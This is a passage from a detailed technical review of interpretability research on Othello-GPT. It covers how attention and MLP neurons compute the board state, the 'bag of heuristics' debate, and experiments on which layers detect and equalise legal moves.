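To test the idea on 64,000 games, the researcher kept only the parts of each attention layer's incoming stream that record whether each disc is "mine", "yours" or flipped, along with the average stream. The colours that the attention wrote from these parts matched those it wrote from the full stream for 81.8% of occupied squares, and for up to 97% in some combinations of layer, position and square. Keeping only the record of flips and the average stream gave 76.8% agreement.

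These figures measure agreement with the network's own attention output, not with the true board. The circuit explains a good deal, since guessing between two colours would be right roughly half the time, but its colour differs from the attention layers' output for nearly one square in five. The researcher called the circuit a rough approximation of something more complicated, and had left out the direction that marks a newly placed disc. The heads also seem to specialise, because in the first four layers different heads have their largest effects on different regions of the board.

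An attention layer that copies an unfinished board also copies its mistakes. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* describes a rule in the first two layers that applies when a player takes A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. The rule pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours", which is often but not always right. In 7 of the 50 games examined, B4 or C4 was "mine". In one of these games, the network's representation of C4 was "yours" after layer 1, ambiguous after layer 2, and "mine" after layer 3. A later position that copied C4 from this one in layer 2 would have received the wrong colour.

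The rule also depends on attention to detect that a player has already taken B4. L0H1, L0H4 and L0H5 carry this information, and without it the rule stays off. Their attention weights stay fairly constant, but the vectors they collect change sharply when B4 appears.

He et al. suspect that outdated board states cause some of the network's illegal moves. Heads inevitably collect old colours along with new ones, and the new information may sometimes be too weak to outweigh the old. The researchers left this for later work.

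### One piece of the board from three positions

He and colleagues also used dictionary learning to find attention combining several positions' boards in their smaller network. Dictionary learning describes each attention or MLP output as a sum of a few learned directions, called features, which people can often interpret. For example, one feature might mean that a certain square holds an opponent's disc. With the attention weights held fixed, a feature's strength in an attention output splits into contributions from each source position, head and earlier feature, so the researchers could trace the feature back to its sources without ablating anything.

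They applied this to a randomly chosen game in which White had just made the eighth move. The strongest feature in the attention output of layer 2 described six squares, and its three largest contributions came from three positions:

- Position 6, White's previous move, supplied a white disc.
- Position 7, Black's last move, supplied three black discs on a diagonal.
- Position 8, the newest move, supplied a disc that White had just flipped, which the MLP in layer 1 had already detected.

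L2H5 carried the contributions from White's two positions, and L2H2 carried the contribution from Black's. The black discs had the opposite label at position 7, so L2H2 also had to swap their label. In each case the main head accounted for 105% to 113% of the contribution, so the other heads together slightly opposed it. This is a clear example of attention assembling a board from partial boards, since layer 2 can read only what the first two layers have computed.

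Responsibility isn't always so neatly divided. In another example, two heads in layer 0 together supplied the information about a single disc.

The three contributions account for only a small part of the feature's strength. He and colleagues say most of the rest came from features with the same or nearly the same meaning. They present these circuits as case studies and don't claim the network always works this way.

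### What a map of layer 7 would miss

A map of layer 7's attention at position 19 would show none of the steps that determined D3's colour. Layer 0 had already broadcast which squares were occupied, and layer 1 had copied the colour from position 16 and corrected it for White's new move. Cao and colleagues read the board from the residual stream after layer 5 because the readout is already highly accurate there. Layer 7's heads would also be misleading about how the network tracks colours, since only about two of the eight follow one player.

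Showing the earlier layers' attention maps as well would be of limited help. The layer 1 map would show heads that follow one player and attend less to distant moves, but it would look nearly the same in a game where D3 had never flipped. Position 16 mattered because its vector recorded the flip. Finding that out required measuring how much each position's contribution to the attention output changed the probe's reading of D3.

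## How MLP blocks compute and hold the board state

In the game with the disc on D3, the attention in layer 1 delivered the disc's old colour, and the MLP in the same layer changed it to the new one. Claims about what the weights store, what the neurons compute and what the residual stream holds each need their own evidence, but people sometimes merge them when they summarise results like this as "the MLPs store the board".

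An MLP's weights are the same in every game and at every position, so they can store general rules about Othello but not the board of a particular game. To support the claim that they store such rules, a researcher has to read a rule from the weights themselves.

MLP neurons compute updates for the current game. A neuron's activation depends on the moves so far and affects later components only through the vector the neuron adds to the residual stream. The evidence comes from switching neurons off or measuring how much each one changes a probe's reading of the board.

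Probes can read the board state from the residual stream with 99.6% accuracy after layer 6, and editing it there changes the network's moves. But these results don't show which components computed the board state, because a probe would be just as accurate if attention alone had computed it.

### MLPs as key-value memories

The idea that MLPs store things comes from research on language models. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that MLPs make up about two thirds of a transformer's parameters but had received far less study than attention. (In Othello-GPT, they account for about 17 of the 25 million.) Leaving out constant terms, they wrote the MLP as

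$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(x\cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

where $f$ is the nonlinear function, $k_i$ is the key of neuron $i$ and $v_i$ is its value. The key determines when the neuron responds, and the value is what it writes to the residual stream. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) uses the same description for neurons that help language models with arithmetic.

The MLP formula closely resembles an older design called a key-value memory, which compares an input with a set of keys and returns a weighted mix of their values. Softmax makes the weights in a key-value memory add up to 1, but an MLP has no such limit, so hundreds of neurons can respond strongly at once.

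Geva and colleagues studied what the keys detect in a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia, with 4,096 neurons per layer. They picked 160 neurons at random, found the 25 pieces of text that activated each one most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. A neuron in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows.

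The researchers then applied the unembedding to each neuron's value, much as the logit lens does to the residual stream. They checked whether the top word matched the word following the text that most activated the neuron. The two almost never matched in the first ten layers, but the match rate then rose to 3.5%, thousands of times better than chance. They suggested that early layers may encode information differently from the output layer. Another possible reason, based on Othello-GPT, is that an early neuron may write something other than a prediction, such as the colour of D4.

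An MLP usually combines many stored items at once, so the word "memory" is also misleading if it suggests looking up one at a time. A typical input activated 10% to 50% of the neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from that of every neuron in it.

Later researchers edited MLP weights to change the facts a language model gives, and *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) counts this as strong evidence that MLPs are one place where these models store facts. The weights can store a fact like Paris being the capital of France because it is the same in every prompt, but whether D4 is black or white depends on the board. This evidence therefore supports the idea that an MLP's weights store rules, and has little bearing on where the model holds the current board state.

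### From the old colours to the new ones

At the newest position, the MLP's input vector contains everything required to update the board. It combines the newest move's own vector, present from the start, with a rough version of the colours before that move, which attention has added. The MLP has to mark the new disc as "yours" and change every disc that the move enclosed from "mine" to "yours".

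A single neuron could do this for one line of discs. Suppose White has just played F5, the discs on E4 and D3 are black, and C2, further along the same diagonal, is white. Black moves next, so E4 and D3 enter the MLP as "mine" and C2 as "yours". An invented neuron could add 1 for each of four conditions (F5 is the newest move, E4 is "mine", D3 is "mine", and C2 is "yours") and then subtract 3. The result is 1 if all four hold and 0 or less otherwise. If the neuron responds only to positive inputs, it responds exactly when White has enclosed E4 and D3 in this way, and its value could push both squares towards "yours" and "flipped".

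An 8-by-8 board has at most 1,036 combinations of a new disc and a disc that could enclose a line with it. Each MLP in Othello-GPT has 2,048 neurons, so a single MLP would have enough neurons for the whole flipping rule if attention supplied the old colours correctly. In the early layers, attention doesn't always do so, and even an exact rule gives wrong flips when the old colours are wrong.

The probes for flipped discs show that the model's record of flips improves over several layers. Nanda and colleagues scored these probes by F1 rather than accuracy because most squares don't flip on any given move, so a probe that always predicted "not flipped" would have high accuracy.

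| After layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score for flipped discs | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The largest gains come in layers 1 and 2. But each probe reads the stream after both the attention and the MLP have run, so the scores don't show which of the two recorded the flips. To find out, a researcher has to look at individual components.

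### L1N421, a rule that is often right

*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* follows the square C4 through a game in which a player has just taken A4. After layer 0, a probe gives "mine" and "yours" roughly equal probability for C4. After layer 1, it correctly reads C4 as "yours". The MLP in layer 1 made this change by contributing −0.77 to the probe's "mine" score, while the attention in that layer slightly opposed it, contributing +0.19.

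The largest single contribution came from L1N421, the neuron behind the rule that pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours" when a player takes A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. Since D4 is always occupied, these conditions guarantee an unbroken line of discs from A4 to D4. If the move enclosed the discs on B4, C4 and D4, they are now "yours".

The note compares this game with another in which B4 was still empty when a player took A4. The table shows what each component added to the neuron's input, before the neuron's own constant term:

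| Source | B4 and C4 occupied | B4 empty |
|---|---|---|
| Starting vector | 1.00 | 1.16 |
| Attention, layer 0 | 1.50 | 0.20 |
| MLP, layer 0 | 1.12 | −0.58 |
| Attention, layer 1 | −0.08 | −0.31 |
| Total | 3.54 | 0.48 |

Two neurons in layer 0 explain most of the MLP's contribution. L0N260 activates when a player has just taken A4, and it excites L1N421 in both games. L0N377 activates only if B4 is still empty at that point, and it suppresses L1N421 more strongly than L0N260 excites it. If B4 is occupied, the signal from layer 0's attention heads keeps L0N377 inactive, so L1N421 can activate.

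This explanation is unusually detailed, but it has gaps. Layer 0 attention also contributes directly to L1N421, accounting for 1.3 of the difference of about 3.1 between the two games. The note doesn't explain that contribution, or how the network checks that C4 is occupied.

L1N421 supplied about 37% of the change in C4, and about 60% of its activation came from a player having just taken A4. Multiplying these percentages gives the note's estimate that this simple rule explains 20% to 25% of the change. Two other neurons in the same MLP, L1N1845 and L1N865, supplied another 30%. They also push several squares in this line towards "yours", so even a single square's colour depends on several overlapping rules.

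The rule for L1N421 leaves out the far end of the line, so the neuron doesn't depend on whether the new disc has enclosed anything along that line. The move to A4 may have captured discs along the edge or a diagonal instead, leaving B4 and C4 as they were. Cao and colleagues describe the neuron as part of a circuit for the enclosing rule, which slightly overstates what it does.

The note tests the rule on 50 games. In six of them, B4 or C4 was empty, and L1N421 correctly stayed inactive. It activated in the other 44, pushing both squares in the right direction in 37 games and at least one square in the wrong direction in seven.

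The model corrected all of these errors by the end of layer 4. The seven games contain nine squares that were "mine" but that L1N421 pushed towards "yours". A probe first read one of them correctly after layer 1, five after layer 3 and three after layer 4. For the first of these, other contributions to the residual stream must have outweighed the neuron's. In two of the games, the probe had already misread a square as "yours" after layer 0, so L1N421 can't have started those errors. Nobody has traced which components make the corrections.

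### L1N1411 and a test of flip rules

The researcher who proposed the previous colour circuit found a neater example in the game with D3. The layer 1 MLP marked D3 as both "flipped" and "yours", and the researcher traced this to neuron L1N1411.

Judging by its weights, this neuron responds when a new disc on H7, G6 or F5 encloses a line of discs ending at C2, which must already be "yours". D3 and E4 flip in each case, so it makes sense for one neuron to cover all three. Unlike L1N421, this neuron's response depends on the far end of the line, which brings it close to the actual rule of Othello.

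After seeing other neurons like this, the researcher tested whether they explain how the network flips discs in general. Each rule on the list specified the "yours" disc at the end of the line, the direction of the line, and the number of "mine" discs to flip. A neuron counted as following a rule if its average activation over 10,000 games was more than 0.17 higher when the rule applied than when it didn't. The nonlinear function in Othello-GPT's neurons never goes below about −0.17, so a gap of that size suggests the neuron's activation is positive when the rule applies and negative otherwise. Most rules had few or no matching neurons, but some had a great many, especially in the later layers.

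The researcher then worked out which rules applied to a move, kept the neurons that matched them, and replaced all the other neurons' activations with their averages. If the rules described the MLP well, the remaining neurons should still have flipped the right discs. The researcher used a probe to check this on the squares whose "flipped" reading normally changes in that layer, and compared the results with those of the intact network. As a baseline, the researcher replaced the activations of all the neurons.

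Keeping the matching neurons generally worked no better than the baseline. It helped only in later layers, where so many neurons matched that much of the MLP was still running normally.

This is evidence against the idea that each flip rule has its own few neurons. It isn't decisive, because the researcher thoroughly checked the set-up only on L1N1411, where it worked, and thought the code might have a bug. The threshold may also have let in neurons that only correlate with a rule. Besides, a neuron such as L1N421 clearly helps to update the board but doesn't properly fit any listed rule, because it doesn't depend on the far end of the line.

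### A bag of heuristics?

The note on L1N421 conjectures that Othello-GPT works out the board by adding up the outputs of a very large number of similar rules. The note's 2024 project called this a "bag of heuristics". On this view, each rule covers a small part of the board and is often but not always right, and the errors mostly cancel in the sum.

L1N421 fits this description well. The project also found that the neuron's rule doesn't apply to the same pattern of discs elsewhere on the board. A probe's reading of a square often rises and falls repeatedly through layers 0 to 4, as one would expect if some rules correct others. The team couldn't rule out that the network also uses a single compact algorithm, but thought this less likely.

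One reply is that an exact algorithm can look just as disorderly when it runs in parallel. A person adding two binary numbers works from right to left and carries a 1 whenever necessary. A circuit limited to a few steps can't do this, so it checks separately for each pair of places whether a carry starts at one and reaches the other. A carry starts where both numbers have a 1 and continues through every place where at least one of them does. Two eight-digit numbers require 36 separate checks, and someone who examined one of them would be unlikely to guess that the circuit does addition. But one short description generates all 36, so the circuit does run an algorithm.

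Othello-GPT has a similar problem, because it must process up to 60 moves in eight layers. An MLP also can't reuse one neuron's check on a different part of the board, so even a regular algorithm would need separate neurons for separate squares. Finding many local rules therefore doesn't show whether the model uses a regular algorithm. That depends on whether a short description could generate the rules and whether they are exact.

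L1N421 looks like a heuristic, since its rule was wrong in 7 of 44 games and doesn't carry over to other squares. L1N1411 looks more like part of a regular algorithm. The researcher who ran the flip-rule test considered the result mild evidence against the bag-of-heuristics view, because the neurons didn't seem to implement the rules. But three parameters generate every rule on that list, as they would in a regular parallel algorithm. The result therefore seems to be at least as much evidence against that kind of algorithm as against a collection of rougher, overlapping rules.

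We might also expect the rules to be rough, because the network can't finish the board at one position before starting on the next, so it has to update colours that are still partly guesses. A rule that is right five times out of six may be useful then, as long as later layers can correct the errors.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, looked for rules by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. The tree predicts the neuron's activation from a short series of yes-or-no questions about the squares, the newest move and the flipped discs. The well-described neurons were concentrated in layers 5 and 6, where many of them detect legal moves. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when they replaced such neurons with their trees, but accuracy dropped sharply when they removed the neurons or fixed them at their average activations.

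This is good evidence that those two layers use real rules. It is weaker evidence for layers 0 to 4, where Singh and colleagues think the network builds the board in a more distributed way. Their trees could test at most four conditions in a row, and they acknowledge that a rule with five conditions may not fit. Flipping three discs in a line takes five conditions: the new disc, the three discs, and the disc at the far end.

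### A smaller board and cleaner features

Individual neurons may also be the wrong units to examine, because a network can represent more things than it has neurons, and one neuron then responds to several unrelated patterns. *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, 2026) tries to separate these patterns in a six-layer network that plays on a 6-by-6 board. It replaces one MLP at a time with a transcoder, a much wider MLP in which only a small fraction of the units, called features, are active at once. Each original MLP had 512 neurons, and each transcoder had 8,192 features, many of them never active. With a transcoder in place, the network still chose legal moves at least 99.3% of the time, compared with 99.6% before.

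The board state becomes easier to decode with depth in this network too. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified 79.0% of squares correctly after layer 0 and 98.0% after layer 4, but its accuracy fell to 96.8% after layer 5. Zhang suggests that the last layer prepares the output instead of keeping the board state easy to decode.

The features, on the other hand, become harder to describe. For each one, Zhang fitted a decision tree that could draw on about 700 yes-or-no properties of the game and ask up to ten questions in a row. The last two columns show the share of features whose activity the tree predicted with an F1 score above each cut-off:

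| Layer | Average features active at once | F1 above 0.99 | F1 above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.6 | 58.1% | 84.9% |
| 1 | 10.3 | 16.7% | 75.7% |
| 2 | 16.8 | 10.4% | 67.5% |
| 3 | 19.2 | 4.9% | 48.7% |
| 4 | 29.9 | 4.1% | 57.6% |
| 5 | 227.9 | 1.8% | 70.8% |

Many of the layer 0 features record simple facts about the list of moves. One is active until a player takes either of two particular opening squares. A layer 1 feature detects the end of the game, activating when there are at least 28 discs and fewer than three legal moves. In layer 4, one feature tracks whether a single square holds an opponent's disc, but most of the features there that Zhang couldn't explain seem to involve the directions and locations of flips. If so, the part of the computation that is hard to describe simply is also the part where the flip-rule test failed.

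The steep fall from 58.1% to 1.8% depends on the strict cut-off. At a cut-off of 0.90, the share drops until layer 3 and then recovers to 70.8% by layer 5, although Zhang warns that most of the layer 5 trees are too long for a person to understand. The result also depends on the list of properties. Both a single tree and a random forest, which combines many trees, failed on about 13% of the features. Zhang concludes that the list lacks the right concepts for those features.

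The strict figures seem to contradict Singh and colleagues, who found the most rule-like neurons late in the network, but the two studies used different networks and standards. Singh and colleagues counted a neuron as rule-like if a tree explained 70% of the variation in its activation, while Zhang's stricter cut-off requires an almost exact match. Transcoders may not be needed. In language models, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that the MLP's own neurons are nearly as easy to interpret as features from a related method.

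A more serious problem is that Zhang trained the transcoders to preserve the network's predictions but not to match the MLPs' outputs. Such transcoders can lead to the same moves while computing something different from the MLPs they replace. The almost unchanged predictions therefore don't quite support Zhang's conclusion that any features that remain unexplained must reflect the network itself.

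Zhang also tested whether changing individual features affects the network's moves, using a single 32-move game. At one point in layer 0, Zhang swapped the activations of two features so that the transcoder represented a move to square 18 instead of the actual move to square 32. The probability of moves that were legal only after the real move fell from 12.7% to 0.2%. The probability of the one move that would have been legal only after the false move rose from 0.05% to 14.1%.

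In layer 4, Zhang switched off nine features related to an opponent's disc on square 8. The probability of a move that would be legal only without that disc rose from 0.02% to 7.4%, and switching off an unrelated feature had no such effect. But the probability of moves that were legal only with the disc fell only from 25.7% to 21.8%. The edit was therefore far from complete, as expected if the stream already held information about the disc from earlier layers. The same edit in layers 2 and 3 had almost no effect, perhaps because other features or later layers supplied the same information.

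These interventions support the claim that the features of an MLP's replacement compute updates that the rest of the network uses. They also show why we can't say that any single MLP contains the board, since removing what one layer wrote about a disc leaves much of that information in place.

### How good is the board in the stream?

In *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders, a form of dictionary learning, to study what the residual stream holds at each depth of an eight-layer Othello network. The features that best identified a square's state were concentrated on corners and edges after layer 0 (the first layer), and more on the centre after layers 1 and 3. Central discs flip often, so the team suggests the later features may track changes in the game. The pattern held across ten training runs of the autoencoders.

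They also compared the input weights of individual MLP neurons with the probe's directions for "mine". The matching neurons were scattered across the board with no clear pattern. This is consistent with many neurons together updating the board state, but a match between weights and a probe doesn't show that a neuron affects the network's moves.

Du and colleagues' most novel finding is a set of features for stable discs, which can't flip for the rest of the game. These features appeared mainly after layers 1 to 3. The team connects stability with long-term planning, which seems doubtful for a network trained on random moves, although knowing which discs are stable could help it track colours. Their definition is also too broad, because it counts any edge disc next to a stable disc as stable, whatever the two discs' colours. A black disc next to a white corner can still flip if White plays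 on its other side. The features varied between training runs, and the team accepts that the features may instead represent combinations of corners and edges.

Some of the literature treats an accurate board representation and local heuristics as rival explanations. Zhang, for example, cites *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) as arguing that Othello-GPT relies mainly on local heuristics instead of a coherent model of the board, but the paper argues nearly the reverse. Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on Othello games and concluded that the results support the idea of an internal model of the board, and that the networks learn the game's structure instead of merely memorising patterns. They didn't test how the MLPs compute anything.

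The world model and the bag of heuristics are compatible ideas, because the world model here is the board state held in the residual stream, and the bag of heuristics describes how the network computes it. Hundreds of rough rules could produce a board that is 99.6% accurate, so finding the board in the stream doesn't show that the network computed it with a neat algorithm.

High probe accuracy must be judged against a fair baseline, however. *How High Is 0.6?* compared the probes with its baseline board without flips and found that the evidence for a world model was strongest with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", and weaker with black-and-white labels.

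The training games matter too. Cao and colleagues describe tests by Vafa and others of the version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games. When two openings led to the same board, this network sometimes predicted a move after one but not the other. When the testers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. The version trained on random games did not have these problems. Cao and colleagues warn that a network can predict legal moves and give nearly perfect probe readings while probably relying on memorised patterns from its training games.

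## What the last layers of Othello-GPT do

Othello-GPT's representation of the board is essentially complete by the end of layer 5, and Cao and colleagues could decode it hardly any better after layers 6 and 7. But the network also has to determine which moves are legal, because it outputs a score for each of 60 moves. The MLPs in layers 5 and 6 seem to do most of this. The role of the attention in layer 7 is harder to determine.

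### Neurons that detect legal moves

Researchers on the 2024 project that proposed the bag of heuristics looked for MLP neurons that detect the lines of discs that make a move legal. Each line, which they called a board pattern, starts at an empty square, passes through one or more "yours" discs and ends at a "mine" disc. There are 1,036 of these patterns. Most moves can be made legal by any of 15 to 18 patterns, and one neuron may detect several of them, so the researchers checked whether each neuron was active when any of its patterns was on the board and inactive otherwise.

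On 60,000 board positions, 610 neurons passed this test with an F1 score above 0.99. Of these, the neurons in layers 4 to 6 that each serve a single move cover 75.2% of the 1,036 patterns. Lowering the F1 cut-off to 0.9 and including neurons that serve more than one move raises coverage to 90.6%. If these percentages are based on all 1,036 patterns, coverage cannot reach 100%, because 76 of the patterns belong to the four centre squares, where nobody ever plays.

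*Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* examines a neuron of this kind, L5N1393. It seems to detect that C1 is empty, D2 is "yours" and E3 is "mine" (numbering rows from 1), which makes C1 a legal move. Nanda found it by comparing a move list after which C1 was legal with a copy in which a different thirtieth move made C1 illegal. Copying this one neuron's activation from the original run into the altered one restored 75% of the difference in C1's logit.

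The reverse swap showed that no single tested neuron was necessary for the move, so the network has other ways to support it. The simple description of L5N1393 is also incomplete. Nearly all of the neuron's high activations occurred when the pattern was on the board, but the neuron was often inactive when the pattern was there.

In the 2024 project, ablating pattern neurons one at a time in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the matching move by only 1.5% on average. The drop is in the expected direction, but ablating neurons singly doesn't show how much the network relies on them as a group.

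### Removing the detectors for one line

Singh and colleagues ran a better test using short decision trees, which explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. The researchers could also use the trees to find every neuron that should respond to a given pattern and remove those neurons together.

For each of the 60 playable squares, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column. They picked one of the two at random and set the neurons for that pattern to zero. If the trees are right, this should hurt the model's prediction of the move when it is legal along the chosen line, and do much less when it is legal along the other line, which serves as the control.

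| Effect of removing the neurons | All squares, chosen line | All squares, control | Outer 48 squares, chosen line | Outer 48 squares, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the move's logit | 1.61 | 0.72 | 1.85 | 0.68 |
| Fall in its probability | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Cases below 10% of the original probability | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Cases below 1% of the original probability | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.8% |

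The neurons clearly matter more for the chosen line, but how much more depends on the measure. The logit falls by a little over twice as much as in the control. The five- to tenfold difference given in the paper's summary holds only for the strictest measures, and only outside the middle of the board.

Even with these neurons removed, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability in about 70% of cases. Singh and colleagues conclude that they have missed other mechanisms. Some of the neurons they missed could be among the 1,135 in layer 5 that the trees describe poorly, or in other layers.

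The network also remained very good at ranking legal moves above illegal ones, because their logits are normally far apart. In one example, the ablation cut a legal move's logit from 8.6 to 4.0, which was still above the illegal moves' logits of about 2.2. A researcher who counted only illegal predictions would have concluded that these neurons hardly matter.

### Why layer 7 lowers the scores of legal moves

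Layer 7 also has pattern neurons, but these lower the probability of the matching move instead of raising it. Ablating them in the 2024 project raised that probability by 15% on average. Their output vectors point almost directly away from the unembedding vector for that move.

The network detects that a move is legal and then makes it less likely. The project's explanation is that the training games were random, so the network has to give all legal moves equal logits, as well as rank them above illegal ones.

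An invented example shows why giving legal moves equal probability takes extra computation. Suppose only two moves are legal, and each line that makes a move legal adds 3 to its logit. If one move encloses discs along one line and the other along three, their logits are 3 and 9. Softmax would make the second move about 400 times as likely as the first, although each should have a probability of one half. A layer 7 neuron that detects the three lines could subtract the surplus of 6.

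The size of the measured effect is plausible on this account. If ten moves are legal and the 15% is in percentage points, removing a neuron raises one move's probability from 10% to 25%. That requires the move's logit to rise by only about 1.1.

This may also explain why ablating a detector in layer 5 or 6 has so little effect. With less support for the move, layer 7 would have less surplus to subtract, which would offset part of the drop in the move's logit. Equalising the logits could also account for the compensation in the last MLP that Nanda attributed to dropout.

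Singh and colleagues left layer 7 out of their replacement tests because simple rules describe it poorly and it seems to refine the output. This fits the equalising account, since the right amount to subtract from a move depends on how much support every other legal move has.

### When a change to the board comes too late

If layers 5 and 6 turn the board into moves, editing the board after those layers should have little effect. Hazineh and colleagues found this, which surprised them.

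In one experiment, researchers took a board position and two possible next moves, and ran Othello-GPT on the second move. At one layer, they replaced the latest move's vector with one that a probe would decode as the board after the first move. Over 50 games, they compared the resulting logits with those from an unedited run on the first move. Edits in the middle layers made the logits much more similar, but edits in the last two layers had almost no effect, even though probes could decode the board there almost perfectly.

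After layer 7, only the unembedding remains, and it cannot check lines of discs. An edit made after layer 6 can still affect the attention and MLP of layer 7, but the detectors in layers 5 and 6 have already written their results to the stream. The board that the probe finds there is mostly left over from computation in earlier layers. High probe accuracy late in a network is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the information there.

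### Legal moves before a complete board

Othello-GPT's progression from board to legal moves is clearest in the first half of the game. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half, the legal moves often become readable before the full board does.

They suggest that the network may combine "empty" with cruder features, such as whether a square is on the border or surrounded by "mine" discs. The 2024 project found signs of such shortcuts. Under the logit lens, illegal moves next to occupied squares tend to score higher than other illegal moves, possibly because the network has detected a neighbouring disc but not yet checked for an enclosed line. The project also found "clock neurons", which respond mainly to the move number. These could help because a corner can't be legal in the first few moves but often is near the end.

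The probes become less accurate late in the game. The network may not compute the full board state because a shortcut works well enough, or it may have learned the shortcut because the full board state is hard to compute. Nanda and colleagues leave the question open. They also consider a third possibility, in which early layers roughly predict the legal moves and later layers use the board state to correct the prediction.

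Hazineh and colleagues also found that their edits worked less well late in the game, and thought the network might then rely on surface statistics. Chiu and colleagues, writing about the same project, suspect instead that the trend comes from how the similarity measure behaves when the number of legal moves changes. Nanda and colleagues' edits to several layers at once still worked late in the game, so the network can't be relying on surface statistics alone.

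*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* offers weak support from a smaller network. It separately measures how much predicting the next move and helping later positions contribute to each square's representation. The share from predicting the next move generally shrinks as the game goes on, though the results are noisy.

### Keeping only the last attention output

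So far, attention in layer 7 has had no obvious job. The most striking evidence that it has one comes from the researcher who proposed the previous colour circuit. The MLP in layer 7 normally receives $x^7 + a^7$, the residual stream after layer 6 plus the output of layer 7's attention. The researcher replaced this sum with

$$x^1 + a^7$$

where $x^1$ is the stream after layer 0. This removes everything that layers 1 to 6 wrote at that position, including the finished board and the output of the legal-move detectors, except for what the last attention layer passes on.

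The network still predicted legal moves well. On 1,024 games, its top move was illegal 0.061% of the time, compared with 0.007% for the intact network. The F1 score, which presumably compares the full set of predicted moves with the legal ones, fell from 0.993 to 0.961.

Errors in the top move became almost nine times as common, but they were very rare to begin with. If the test covered 59 predictions per game, the altered network made about 37 illegal moves and the intact network about 4. The rates also aren't comparable across test sets, because the intact network's legal rate in *How High Is 0.6?* was 99.94%, so it made errors there as often as the altered network did here.

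The strongest evidence that attention in Othello-GPT's last layer, layer 7, matters is that its output carries nearly everything the final MLP needs, even though the model has already finished computing the board state by then.

However, $a^7$ came from an intact run, in which the attention in layer 7 read streams that contained the outputs of layers 1 to 6. The replacement happened only afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show that layers 0 and 7 could predict legal moves by themselves. The researcher also tried replacing later layers, such as 3 to 5, with averages at early positions, and layers 1 and 2 with averages at late positions, but performance dropped.

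The experiment also doesn't show that the network needs layer 7's attention when the rest of the stream is in place. The logit lens applied just before layer 7 already gives a legal top move 99.6% of the time. The stream and the last attention output seem to carry much of the same information, and either is nearly enough to produce a legal top move. Keeping $x^7$ and replacing $a^7$ with its average would measure what the attention adds.

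### A map that hardly changes

Attention maps in Othello-GPT look much the same from game to game. The variance per attention weight averages 0.0007 across the network. It would be about 0.032, some 46 times as large, for a head that put all its weight on one of 30 positions, picked at random in each game.

If the attention weights were completely fixed, the layer 7 map for move 30 would be the same in every game, whether or not C1 was legal. The attention output would still differ between positions where C1 is legal and those where it isn't, because the heads would collect different vectors. In the replacement experiment, then, the information about legal moves must come mostly from those vectors, which an attention map doesn't show.

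The 0.0007 is an average over the whole network. Layer 7 may vary more, since the fractional head counts in Hazineh and colleagues' results come mostly from the last two layers. A separate figure for layer 7 would show how much we can learn about a particular position from its attention map.

### Heads that attend to the first and last moves

About two of layer 7's eight heads attend to the first move, and about two more attend to the last one or two moves. Chiu and colleagues say that such heads do little to process information for the prediction. They base this on attention maps and on the failure of late edits to the board, and did not ablate the heads.

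They are probably right about the first-move heads. Because of the causal mask, the residual stream at the first position depends only on the opening move, and Black has only four options. A head that attends only to that position can therefore output at most four different vectors across all games, which can't describe the board at move 30. The first position also looks like an attention sink. Cao and colleagues found that its vector had a length of about 300 after layer 5, compared with about 23 at other positions.

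Chiu and colleagues' appendix suggests that the last-move heads read a board state that earlier layers have already computed. Some of these heads attend to the newest move, which is the position where the network is making its prediction, so they read from and write to the same position's stream. This could explain the replacement experiment without any late transfer between moves, because the heads may have carried the newest position's finished state around the point where the researcher removed it.

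This is an inference, but a result in Nanda's blog post supports it. In the comparison that led to L5N1393, he also copied the output of individual heads from one run to the other, and L7H0 had the largest effect. The first 29 moves were the same in both runs, so the streams at those positions were too. L7H0's output could therefore differ only if it collected different content from position 30 or if its attention weights changed. If the weights are nearly constant, the head was mainly passing on position 30's own state. Hazineh and colleagues list the first head of the last layer, which appears to be the same head, as a last-move head.

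A single head could carry a score for each of the 60 possible moves in this way, because it passes on 64 numbers.

An ablation could test this directly. At the newest position $i$, the layer 7 attention output is the sum of two parts:

$$s_i = \sum_h a_{ii}^h\, x_i W_V^h W_O^h \qquad e_i = \sum_h \sum_{j<i} a_{ij}^h\, x_j W_V^h W_O^h$$

Here $x$ is the normalised stream entering layer 7, so $s_i$ comes from the newest position and $e_i$ from all the earlier ones. One could repeat the researcher's replacement twice, once with $s_i$ set to its average over many games and once with $e_i$ set to its average, leaving the attention weights unchanged.

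If averaging $s_i$ ruins the predictions and averaging $e_i$ doesn't, the last attention layer, layer 7, mostly uses what was already computed at the same position. A heat map would then highlight the newest move, and a reader might conclude that this move alone determined what is legal, even though the vector at its position holds the state of the whole board. If averaging $e_i$ ruins the predictions instead, layer 7 collects important information from earlier moves, and the next step would be to find out which positions supply it.

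## Which attention layers matter in chess networks and language models

It is still unclear how much Othello-GPT needs the attention in layer 7. In chess networks and language models, researchers have measured the effect of particular attention heads and layers more directly. The attention that mattered most was usually before the last layer.

### Leela's look-ahead head

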